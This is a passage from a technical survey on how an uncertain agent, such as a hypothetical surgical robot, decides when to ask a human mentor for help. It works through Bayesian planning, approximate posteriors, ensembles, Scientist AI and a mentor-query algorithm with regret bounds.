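Most practical methods choose each question as if the agent had to act right after getting the answer. Krause and Guestrin note that this approach has no performance guarantee in general.

Suppose the robot has to remove a tumour that is in either the left or the right kidney. The radiologist knows which side the tumour appears on in the scan, and the technician knows whether the machine mirrored the scan. The robot considers left and right equally likely for the side shown in the scan, and it considers the scan equally likely to be mirrored or not. Operating on the correct side is worth 1, operating on the wrong side is worth −100, doing nothing is worth 0, and each query subtracts 0.2.

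- With no answers, operating is worth −49.5 on average, so the robot does nothing and gets 0.
- With one answer, from either person, the correct side is still a coin toss. The robot again does nothing, so a single answer has a value of 0 and a query loses 0.2.
- With both answers, the robot knows the correct side and gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

An agent that looks one step ahead therefore never asks, and the patient goes untreated. Looking two steps ahead solves this case, but if the robot needed to know ten facts before any of them was useful, it would have to look ten steps ahead.

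Real questions often overlap instead of depending on each other like this, and then looking one step ahead works better. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found a negligible difference between their one-step rule and full planning on the dialogue problem with four possible models. Krause and Guestrin found a larger difference when they simulated asking experts which parts of a DNA sequence belonged to a certain type of region. After six questions, the optimal plan's classification error was 25% lower than the one-step method's.

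### Why posterior sampling needs a separate check

Posterior sampling avoids planning over beliefs because the agent draws one hypothesis and plans as if it were true. The agent then has no reason to ask a mentor for help, since it believes it already knows the best action. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, study an agent that sees its reward only if it accepts a penalty, so a query reveals a number instead of a mentor's action. They point out that posterior sampling never queries, because an agent that takes its model to be correct has nothing to learn. Adding optimistic bonuses for uncertain rewards fails for the same reason.

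In an environment with traps, posterior sampling can be dangerous even when a safe plan exists under every hypothesis. Moldovan and Abbeel's example of a place with an unknown way back shows why. Suppose a surgical robot can earn 1 point by moving its instrument into a cavity with two exits. One exit is safe, and the other tears an artery, which loses 100 points. The robot considers each exit equally likely to be the safe one.

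Under either hypothesis, the best plan is to go in and leave by the safe exit. Posterior sampling therefore always sends the instrument in and picks the wrong exit half the time. Its average result is 1 − 50 = −49. Drawing a new hypothesis before leaving doesn't help, because the robot has learned nothing about the exits. An agent that plans over its beliefs would go in because it could ask the surgeon which exit is safe, and would get 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Without a surgeon to ask, it would stay out.

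Kosoy's delegation rule also handles this case. The robot can enter on its own, but under each hypothesis there is one exit the surgeon would never use, so the robot delegates the choice of exit to her.

### Searching a tree of possible futures

Guez and colleagues developed BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning), which looks many steps ahead without examining every history. Before each real action, the agent builds a tree of possible futures by repeating these steps:

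1. It draws one world-model from its current posterior.
2. It simulates a future in that model. Within the tree, it chooses the action with the best average result so far, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
3. When the simulation reaches a new point, the agent adds it to the tree and continues with a simple, partly random policy.
4. It uses the total reward to update the averages of the actions it chose along the way.

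After thousands of simulations, the agent takes the action with the best average result. The bonus for unfamiliar actions does no harm here, because the agent tries them only in simulation.

BAMCP draws the model for each simulation from the agent's starting belief and never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 simulations use a model with a vessel. With the pulse sensor from the earlier example, about 80 simulations with a vessel and 90 without one will reach the point in the tree after a pulse. The share with a vessel there is 0.47, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. The agent therefore plans with the right beliefs at every point in the tree.

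Guez and colleagues gave BAMCP between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds per step on four standard problems, and it did best on all of them. On a problem with nine states, it earned 387.6, compared with 377 for a form of posterior sampling and 326 for a method based on the value of information. In a maze with 264 states, it earned 965, compared with 818 for the value-of-information method. The figures for both rival methods come from an earlier paper that didn't report planning times.

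They also prove that BAMCP's estimates approach the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows without limit. But they warn that this kind of search can favor the wrong plan for a long time if the best one is hidden among mostly bad ones. Asking for help can be such a plan, because the agent takes the penalty first and benefits only if it uses the answer well.

Schulze and Evans found this problem when they adapted BAMCP to an agent that incurs a penalty each time it asks to see its reward. They tested it on a slot machine with two arms, one giving a reward of 1 on 20% of pulls and the other on 80%, with a penalty of 0.5 per query. Over 30 pulls, choosing at random earns 15 on average and always choosing the better arm earns 24, a difference equal to the penalty for 18 queries. A Bayes-optimal agent would query on each of the first few pulls, but BAMCP almost never queried, even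 with 200,000 simulations per decision.

The cause was the simple policy that finishes each simulation. It didn't use what the agent had learned in that simulation, so queries looked like a pure loss. The agent then made no queries in reality either, and the simple policy, which learns only from real rewards, never improved.

Schulze and Evans's improved version, BAMCP++, lets this policy learn during the simulation and runs several simulations from each new point before extending the tree. It performed nearly optimally on the slot machine with more than 15 pulls. With exactly 15, even after 100,000 simulations, the search still wrongly favoured not asking.

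On 25 random MDPs with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ earned 60.2 on average, while a simple rule that asks the first few times the agent tries each action in each state earned 55.7. On a ten-state problem lasting 250 steps, the simple rule did better, earning 42.9 against 32.9. BAMCP++ used the same number of simulations there, but the tree of possible futures was far larger.

### Learning to plan in advance

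The designer can also move most of the computation into training. VariBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a neural network on many tasks drawn from the prior. One part compresses the agent's history into an approximate belief, and another uses that belief and the state to choose an action. Training optimizes the agent's total reward on each task, including the reward it collects while still learning about the task, so it can learn to gather information when that increases later reward. In a small grid with a hidden goal, the trained agent searched much like a Bayes-optimal one.

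At each step, the agent then only has to run the network once, instead of running thousands of simulations. If a query is one of the available actions, the same training could in principle teach the agent when to ask. However, the agent learns by trial and error, so it has to make its fatal mistakes in a simulator, and it will only learn to ask about dangers that occur in the training tasks. Rare dangers need a lot of training. If one task in 10,000 contains a certain trap, a million training tasks include it only about 100 times.

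## Cheaper approximations of the posterior

Sampling a full posterior takes too much computation for most agents, but approximations need less. Some give the posterior a simple shape, some replace it with a few neural networks, and others train a network to output probabilities directly. If an agent uses an approximation to decide when to ask for help, it must preserve the small probability of disaster on which that decision depends.

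An approximation can be accurate in most respects and still fail this test. Suppose the surgical robot's exact posterior gives ordinary tissue a probability of 98% and a vessel 2%, and an approximation gives ordinary tissue 100%. Both probabilities are off by only two percentage points. But if cutting a vessel always causes a disaster, the true risk is 2%, ten times the robot's threshold of about 0.2%. The robot estimates the risk as zero and cuts without asking. Because approximation is NP-hard in general, no fast method is likely to pass the test in every environment, and each one relies on some assumption about the world.

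### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It suits an agent that needs one number for each state, such as how far the state is from danger. A function called the kernel, k(s, s′), describes how closely the values at two states are related, and it usually shrinks as the states get further apart. If the prior mean is zero, then after t noisy measurements the posterior for any state s is a bell curve with

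mean = k(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(s)

Here y lists the measurements, σ² is the variance of their noise, and I is the identity matrix. K is a t × t table of kernel values between the measured states, and k(s) lists the kernel values between s and each measured state.

Suppose the robot measures a safety margin, where anything above 0 is safe. The prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the robot's only measurement so far is 1. At a nearby spot with a kernel value of 0.95, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Even two standard deviations below the mean, the margin is 0.29, so the robot can cut. At a distant spot with a kernel value of 0.1, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 1. Two standard deviations below the mean, the margin is −1.9, so the robot should ask.

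The computing time grows as the cube of the number of measurements because the agent has to invert the t × t matrix. An ordinary computer can easily handle a thousand measurements, but a million would require a matrix with 10^12 entries.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use these formulas to let an agent enlarge a set of safe states. The agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. It starts in a small set that it knows to be safe and repeats the following steps:

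1. It computes a confidence interval for the safety of each state, extending √β standard deviations either side of the mean, and keeps only the part that also lies within its earlier intervals.
2. It counts a state s as safe if some state s′ already in the set satisfies l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here l(s′) is the lower end of the interval for s′, d is the distance between the states, L is the most that safety can change per unit of distance, and h is the lowest acceptable value.
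3. It excludes any state that it can't reach from the existing set, or from which it has no safe way back.
4. Among the remaining states, it considers those where a good measurement could add new states to the set. It travels to the most uncertain of these by a safe route and takes a measurement.

If the lower end of the interval is 0.5 at one spot, h is 0, and safety changes by at most 0.1 per millimetre, then every spot within 5 millimetres of that spot passes step 2.

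Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that safety varies smoothly, as defined by the kernel, and changes no faster than L allows. It also needs very wide intervals. With δ at 1%, 100 measurements, and only one unit of information available from them, the formula for β makes each interval extend more than 480 standard deviations on each side of the estimate.

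In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues instead set β to 2, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations. A state whose lower limit is exactly at the threshold then has about an 8% chance of being unsafe, according to the model. Reducing this to 0.2% would require about 2.9 standard deviations. The threshold provided another margin, though, because it was set at 25° and the simulated Mars rover could climb slopes of 30°. On a map of 120 by 70 metres, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that ignored whether it could get back got stuck, and one that moved at random attempted an unsafe climb.

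The rover acted alone because of the communication delay with Earth. A surgical robot could use the same lower limit to decide when to ask for help. It would act where the limit is above the threshold and call the surgeon everywhere else.

This works only if the smoothness assumption holds. The variance formula doesn't contain y, so the width of the interval depends on where the robot measured and not on what it found. If a narrow vessel runs between two measured spots that the kernel treats as almost identical, the robot will be confident that the gap is safe. Strange measurements elsewhere won't reduce its confidence unless it revises the kernel. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that no method can ensure safety if the safety function can jump and the agent knows nothing else about it.

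### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and the computer searches for the member q that is closest to the posterior p. It usually measures closeness by the KL divergence from q to p:

KL(q‖p) = sum over hypotheses h of q(h) × ln(q(h) ÷ p(h))

The exact value of p(h) depends on the sum in Bayes' rule, but that sum only adds the same constant to the divergence of every q, so the computer can ignore the sum and still find the best q.

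The formula multiplies each term by q(h), so a hypothesis with no probability under q adds nothing, even if it is quite likely under p. But the penalty is large when q puts probability where p has almost none. As a result, q tends to fit one mode of the posterior and leave out the others.

Suppose the posterior has two widely separated modes, ordinary tissue with 98% of the probability and a vessel with 2%, and q has to be a single bell curve. If q fits the ordinary mode exactly, the divergence is ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02. If it fits the vessel mode, the divergence is ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9. A curve wide enough to cover both would put much of its probability in the gap between them, which gives a higher divergence than fitting the ordinary mode. Minimizing the divergence therefore selects ordinary tissue. The divergence is then close to its ideal value of zero, but the robot's risk estimate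 leaves out the vessel.

The approximation q can also miss large modes. In the earlier example with 100 yes-or-no facts, two types of anatomy are equally likely, and a Markov chain can't get from one to the other. If q treats the facts as independent, fitting either type gives a divergence of about 0.69, while giving every fact a probability of 50% gives about 43. The search minimizes the divergence, so it ends at one type or the other, depending on where it started. If a vessel lies under the cut in only one type, the robot will estimate the risk at almost 0% or almost 100%, when it is 50%.

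The opposite divergence, KL(p‖q), does penalize q for missing a mode, and it becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to something possible. But it is an average over p, so estimating it takes samples from the posterior, which the designer was trying to avoid.

Dropout is a convenient form of variational inference for neural networks. Each training step switches off a random selection of the network's units. Gal and Ghahramani proposed doing the same when the network makes predictions. Each pass through the network then gives a slightly different answer, and the spread of the answers serves as a measure of uncertainty. In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) use this spread to decide whether a learner or an expert should act. They report better performance and safety than with earlier methods on a simulated running robot and a simple driving task.

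All of these passes use variations of one trained network, so they may all miss the same mode. A few passes can also miss a rare danger, just as a small sample of models can.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The networks should learn to give the same answer where there is plenty of data, but their answers tend to differ elsewhere because the data constrains them less. The agent uses this disagreement in place of the spread of the posterior.

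Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, switched from dropout to ensembles after comparing methods on fitting a curve through eight points. They found that the ensembles' uncertainty looked most like that of a Gaussian process. But they had rescaled every method's total spread to match the Gaussian process, so the comparison tested where each method was uncertain but not whether the amount of uncertainty was right, which an agent that applies a threshold also needs.

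Their method extends DAgger, in which a learner imitates an expert and collects the expert's actions in the situations it encounters. If K networks propose actions a_1 to a_K, the learner takes their average and acts only if two conditions hold:

- **Discrepancy:** the squared distance between the average and the expert's action is at most τ.
- **Doubt:** the variance of the K proposed actions is at most χ.

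Otherwise the expert acts. *CubeDAgger* (2025) uses this rule as a baseline but writes it with the distance and the standard deviation instead of their squares.

Suppose five networks propose cutting to depths of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 millimetres for one patient. The average is 2.0 and the variance is 0.004. For another patient they propose 0.5, 3.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 millimetres. The average is again 2.0, but the variance is 0.8. If χ is 0.1, the robot passes the doubt test for the first patient and hands over to the surgeon for the second.

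The robot can use only the doubt test to decide whether to ask, because checking the discrepancy requires the surgeon's action. The full rule therefore requires her at every step, either to take over or to provide an action for comparison. That may be acceptable during training, but it doesn't meet the requirement that queries become rare.

The doubt test was also more useful than the discrepancy test. When ten networks balanced a simulated pendulum, the doubt test let the learner act mainly near states where it had already seen the expert's choice. The discrepancy test also let the learner act in scattered states where it happened to agree with the expert, and these were often dangerous. When five networks controlled a simulated running robot, the doubt test let the learner improve more for the same loss in the combined performance of learner and expert. This second experiment did not strictly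 measure safety and only scored how far the robot ran.

An ensemble of ten takes about ten times as much computation as one network, which is still much less than full sampling needs. But the doubt test assumes that familiar situations are safe, and Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails where the expert often has to pass close to danger. A surgeon who works beside an artery every day will provide plenty of examples there, so the networks will agree closely, even though a small error could kill the patient. The variance is also in squared millimetres, so it doesn't show whether the risk of disaster is 0.1% or 1%. Menda and colleagues leave the designer to choose both thresholds.

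### When every network is wrong

Networks can also agree on an unfamiliar input because they learned the same mistake. Suppose every vessel in the training data had a detectable pulse. The networks may all learn that no pulse means no vessel, and then all recommend cutting when a patient has a vessel with no detectable pulse. If five networks each missed 10% of dangerous cases independently, all five would miss the same case only 0.001% of the time. If they all missed the same cases, the figure would be 10%, and adding more such networks would not help.

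Recent work on language models gives indirect evidence of this problem. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) cites 2025 studies by Weng and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues to show that several models can reinforce the same plausible but wrong answer. When Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of six advisers' answers with wrong ones, the accuracy of a majority vote fell rapidly. But they planted those errors, and the earlier studies concern models that see one another's answers, so neither result shows how often separately trained networks make the same mistake on unfamiliar inputs.

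Even if the networks don't share mistakes, a small ensemble may contain none that has learned about a rare danger. A larger ensemble makes this less likely, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the share of networks with a given hypothesis matches that hypothesis's posterior probability.

### Training a network to infer

Amortized inference, as in VariBAD, moves most of the computation into training. The designer draws many hypotheses from the prior, simulates evidence under each one, and trains a network to predict the hypothesis from the evidence. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(q), where q is the probability the network assigned to the true hypothesis.

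In the pulse example, about 47% of the simulated patients with a pulse have a vessel. The network therefore gets the lowest average penalty by predicting a vessel with probability 0.47 when there is a pulse, which is the answer from Bayes' rule. With enough examples and a flexible enough network, the same is true for any evidence.

However, the penalty is a poor measure of errors about rare disasters. If the true risk is 1% and the network puts it at 0.1%, the average penalty rises by only 0.014. If the true risk is 50% and the network puts it at 40%, the penalty rises by 0.020. The second error doesn't change what the robot does, because it asks in either case, but the first makes it cut when it should ask. A designer could include more examples of danger in training and correct the probabilities afterwards, but only for dangers that the simulator contains.

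### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies trained inference to a very large set of hypotheses. The assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. There are over 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier work on such problems considered fewer than 20 goals. The person and the assistant get the same reward, 1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one.

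For each of the 1,100 positions in the building area, the assistant's neural network predicts the probability of each of ten block types, counting air. The assistant uses these 11,000 probabilities instead of a list of possible houses. The network also predicts what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses both predictions to search a tree of possible futures.

With a simulated person, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. The best version of a standard method that learns directly from rewards built 7%. Turning off the tree search after training made no difference, so most of the benefit came from what the network had learned. Human participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated human helpers and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed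 that it learned from corrections, sometimes breaking the remaining wrong blocks after a person had broken one or two.

These results show that an agent can act usefully on an approximate belief over a very large number of goals. But separate probabilities for each position don't record which blocks go together. If a house has either a wooden roof or a stone one, the network can give each type a probability of 50% at every position, which doesn't rule out a roof that mixes the two. The surgical robot has the same problem when it stores separate probabilities for a vessel and a faulty sensor. The experiment also had low stakes, because the assistant could remove a wrong block, so it didn't test whether the network could recognize a rare disaster.

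Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. They expect that a model uncertain of the user's goal over a long conversation would have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced Scientist AI, a much more ambitious use of trained inference. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI's main component as a Predictor that estimates the posterior probability of any statement in ordinary language. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives a statement that it will rain in Montreal on a certain day and outputs 0.05.

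Language models learn from text that mixes facts, opinions and lies. The plan for Scientist AI is to label the text first, so that most sources enter the training data as "someone claimed X" and only measurements, proofs and similar records enter as "X is true". The Predictor then has to work out whether each claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop it from imitating the goals of the people who wrote the text. Training also never rewards the Predictor for how its answers affect the world.

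The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations. In the surgical example, the second route gives

P(bleeding) = P(vessel) × P(bleeding if vessel) + P(no vessel) × P(bleeding if no vessel)

With a 47% chance of a vessel, this is 0.47 × 0.30 + 0.53 × 0.01, or about 15%. If the direct answer were 2%, at least one of the Predictor's probabilities would be wrong. Training penalizes such inconsistencies, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a Predictor that wrongly gave a vessel zero probability could produce 1% both directly and through this calculation.

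Separate code uses the Predictor to decide whether to release an answer. It compares the probability of harm with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. If releasing the answer had a 30% chance of causing harm, the system would output "noprediction" instead. A designer could make this output trigger a request for human help.

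Log-odds suit small risks, because an increase from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as one from 10% to 53%. But the guardrail works only if the Predictor can distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Bengio and colleagues' central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a Predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which are the errors that matter most here, and it defines safety relative to the posterior, not to the true state of the world.

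Much of Scientist AI has not been built yet. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the labelling step but give no complete algorithm for it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating the core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero acknowledges that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical testing.

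Existing language models provide some evidence about whether a network can learn to reason this way. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared their answers with exact Bayesian calculations. The models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, they gave nearly exact posteriors over ten pieces of evidence in problems with a simple formula, and running code let them handle harder ones. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's direct answer matches its average over explanations that it has to infer from the evidence, which is the more specific property that Scientist AI relies on. Besides doing the arithmetic well, the surgical robot has to know how likely each sensor reading is under each hypothesis.

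### Tracking the advisers instead of the world

An agent can also avoid most of the computation by keeping a posterior over something much smaller than the world. BaRe-Mem, the method that Feng and colleagues tested with misleading advice, tracks how reliable a language model's advisers are. It describes each answer by a list of numbers x, based on the adviser's identity and the model's internal representation of the question and answer. When the agent later learns whether the answer was right, it records s = 1 if it was and s = −1 if it wasn't. The method assumes that s is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus noise with variance 1, and starts with a bell-curve prior over the weights.

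With these assumptions, the agent can update its posterior exactly after each answer, without going back over the earlier ones. It estimates the probability that a new answer is right as

p = Φ(μ ÷ √(1 + v))

where μ is the predicted value of s, v is the uncertainty about it, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below z. In the simplest case, with a single weight, x always equal to 1 and a prior variance of 1, an adviser starts at 50%. Two right answers raise this to 72%, and a wrong one then lowers it to 59%.

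The agent also estimates its own accuracy, κ, in the same way. If T is the reliability of the best adviser, it expects consultation to give an accuracy of

A = T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

Here ρ is its accuracy with good advice, and δ is how much bad advice lowers its accuracy. It learns ρ and δ from experience, and consults only if A is at least κ. If κ is 66%, ρ is 90% and δ is 20%, it consults when the best adviser is at least 45% likely to be right.

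Feng and colleagues tested this on nine collections of questions with six advisers. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-14B, on the harder questions.

| Share of misleading advice | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy when always consulting | Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | Questions on which BaRe-Mem consults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 25% | 66.5% | 65.6% | 72.8% | 83% |
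| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 75% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 69.9% | 61% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

The agent stayed more accurate than it would have been alone, even when nearly all the advice was wrong. A second model, Phi-4, showed the same pattern. On easier questions, where bad advice did less harm, Qwen3-14B's consultation rate fell only from 87% to 85%. Checking about 170 answers, fewer than 1% of the total, was enough to produce a clear improvement.

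The agent needs the advisers' answers to estimate T, so it must ask them before it can apply this rule. The rule only determines whether to use their advice, so it wouldn't save the surgeon any time. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad.

The reliability estimate also cannot easily represent a very small risk. In the single-weight example, μ approaches 1 and v approaches 0 for an adviser who is never wrong, so the estimate levels off at Φ(1), about 84%, however many right answers the agent sees. This estimate is good enough for choosing between advisers on a quiz, but the surgical robot must determine whether the risk is below 0.2%. Counting right and wrong answers would remove the ceiling, but the robot would need as many right answers in a row as it needed safe cuts in the earlier counting example.

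## Asking when a situation is unlike any seen before

The surgical robot may not need to calculate the probability of a disaster if the surgeon has already handled a nearly identical case. It can do what she did then, and call her when no earlier case is close enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell turned this idea into an algorithm and proved that, under certain conditions, the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as the planned run gets longer. The algorithm relies on an assumption about how far the surgeon's decision in one case carries over to another, rather than on a prior over possible worlds.

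### Local generalization

Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe every situation by a list of n numbers, so any two situations x and x′ have a distance, ‖x − x′‖. Let π(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and let μ_t(x, y) be the probability of getting through step t without a catastrophe if the agent takes action y in situation x. Local generalization is the assumption that there is some constant L such that, for all x and x′,

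|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Both terms on the left concern situation x. They compare the action the mentor would take there with the action she would take in x′. Suppose a situation is described only by the depth of a vessel, and L is 0.01 per millimetre. If the surgeon cut when the vessel was 5.0 mm deep, then cutting at 4.9 mm is at most 0.1 percentage points riskier than whatever she would do at 4.9 mm.

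The assumption does not limit the danger of an action that the mentor never takes. If the mentor always picks the safest action, the assumption follows from the more familiar one that the risk of each action changes only gradually between situations.

### Surviving the whole run

The agent's score is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T steps, which is the product μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T. Each μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t given that none has happened earlier, so the steps don't have to be independent. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, with both facing the same situations.

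This is much stricter than judging the agent by its average step. A robot that takes a one-in-a-million risk at each of a million steps loses only 0.000001 per step on average, but it has a 37% chance of finishing without a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. To achieve this, the designer makes the rule for asking stricter for longer planned runs.

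If the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe sooner or later, both products are close to zero, so their difference is small whatever the agent does. In their conference slides, Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the logarithms of the products. If the surgeon has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing safely and the robot has one in a million, the products differ by less than 0.001, but their natural logarithms differ by 6.9.

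### Why no rule works for every mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, with local generalization alone, an agent whose queries grow more slowly than the number of time steps T has worst-case regret approaching 1. In some environments, then, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. They divide the interval into f equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which action is right there. The right action is always safe, while the wrong action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle, as fast as local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at every edge, a query in one section gives the agent no information about the next.

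Suppose the run lasts a million steps, L is 1, and the agent makes 10,000 queries. The proof sets f to the square root of the product of queries and steps, which makes 100,000 sections. At least 90,000 of them never get a query, so the agent can only guess there. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, with an average risk of catastrophe of 0.0000025 each time, which leaves about a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the number of queries grows as T^(2/3), an agent that runs for 10^12 steps makes 100 million queries, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about four in a million.

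This works only if the number of sections is neither too small nor too large. With few sections, the agent could query them all. With as many sections as steps, each wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least about a 61% chance of staying safe.

The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and every future situation in advance. Better inference wouldn't help, because the proof averages over the coin tosses. A Bayesian agent that knew the sections and knew that a fair coin had settled each one would have exactly the right prior and still fail.

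### Mentors an agent can learn from

The mentor in this construction switches between actions in an arbitrary pattern across an ever-growing number of sections. To exclude such mentors, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity.

The VC dimension is one measure of complexity for a class of policies with two actions. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of policies of the form "cut if the vessel is deeper than some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. At any one depth, some of these policies cut and others don't, but none cuts at one depth, such as 3 mm, and refuses at a greater depth, such as 5 mm. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension of the policy class is f, which grows without limit.

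A finite VC dimension may not be enough if an adversary chooses the situations. Suppose the robot knows that the threshold is between 0 and 10 mm. The adversary shows it a vessel at 5 mm and declares its answer wrong, which leaves half the range. The adversary then picks the middle of that half, and can continue forever without contradicting itself. The Littlestone dimension, which is infinite for thresholds, is the largest number of errors that an adversary can force in this way on the best possible learner.

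The theorem therefore requires either that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are σ-smooth. Smoothness means that the adversary chooses only a probability distribution for the next situation, and that no set of situations can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1 and depths range from 0 to 10 mm, any given interval of 0.01 mm comes up at most 1% of the time, so the adversary can't keep aiming at the exact point where the robot is unsure.

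When no mistake is permanent, an agent can also learn under either of these conditions without a mentor, as long as the right answer is revealed after every step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell conclude that a class learnable without the risk of catastrophe is still learnable with it, provided there is a mentor and local generalization holds. They leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against a full adversary, though they show that it is for some classes. The assumption of local generalization is harder to drop. Without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every error. They prove that this is impossible even with smooth situations and a finite VC dimension.

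### The algorithm

The class may contain infinitely many policies, so the agent first replaces it with a finite list, called a cover. In the smooth case, every policy in the class must agree with some policy on the list in all but a fraction ε of situations. Each policy on the list starts with a weight of 1. The agent then does the following at every step:

1. With probability p, it asks the mentor. It then multiplies the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.
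2. If it has not asked, it draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and considers the action that this policy proposes.
3. It finds the nearest stored case in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that case is more than ε^(1/n) away, or there is none, it asks the mentor, takes her action and stores the new case.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights come from Hedge, a method that Freund and Schapire published in 1997. Hedge normally receives the right answer after every step. In 2024, Russo and colleagues analysed the version with random queries.

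In step 3, the stored case must have the same action as the proposal. Suppose the robot proposes to cut at a depth of 4.9 mm. The surgeon once refused to cut at 4.95 mm, and the nearest depth at which she did cut was 6 mm. The situation looks familiar, but the robot has no nearby example of a safe cut, so it measures the distance to the case at 6 mm and calls the surgeon if 1.1 mm is too far.

### Limiting the number of errors and their cost

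Hedge limits how often the agent's proposal differs from the mentor's action. Policies that often disagree with her lose almost all their weight, and the expected number of wrong proposals is roughly T × ε times the logarithm of the list's length. But Hedge doesn't account for how bad an error is, so one of its few wrong proposals could be to cut through an artery.

The distance check limits the cost. If the agent acts alone, the mentor took the same action in a case at most ε^(1/n) away. By local generalization, acting then adds at most L × ε^(1/n) to the risk. This limit would not be enough if the agent made an error at every step. With a limit of 0.0001 per error, a million errors could make a catastrophe practically certain. Together, the two parts give

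regret ≤ L × ε^(1/n) × number of errors

A smaller ε reduces both the errors and the harm they do, but the agent has to ask more often. The distance check alone can require about 1/ε queries, because it takes roughly 1/ε balls of radius ε^(1/n) to fill a space of n dimensions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell balance these effects by setting ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)) and p to 1/√(εT).

### What the guarantee is worth after a million steps

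With these settings, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with a query shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The table shows the resulting values for a million steps if L is 1 and no two situations are more than one unit apart.

| Dimensions | Largest distance for acting alone | Errors | Regret | Share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
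| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

In one dimension, the robot asks for help at a tenth of its steps and is about one percentage point more likely than the surgeon to cause a catastrophe. In ten dimensions, it asks at nearly three-quarters of its steps, and the bound allows a gap of 52 percentage points. Matching the one-dimensional figures in ten dimensions would require a run of 10^42 steps.

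The robot makes most of these queries at random to train Hedge, not because a situation is unfamiliar. In one dimension, it makes about 100,000 random queries and only about 10,000 because a case is too far from earlier ones.

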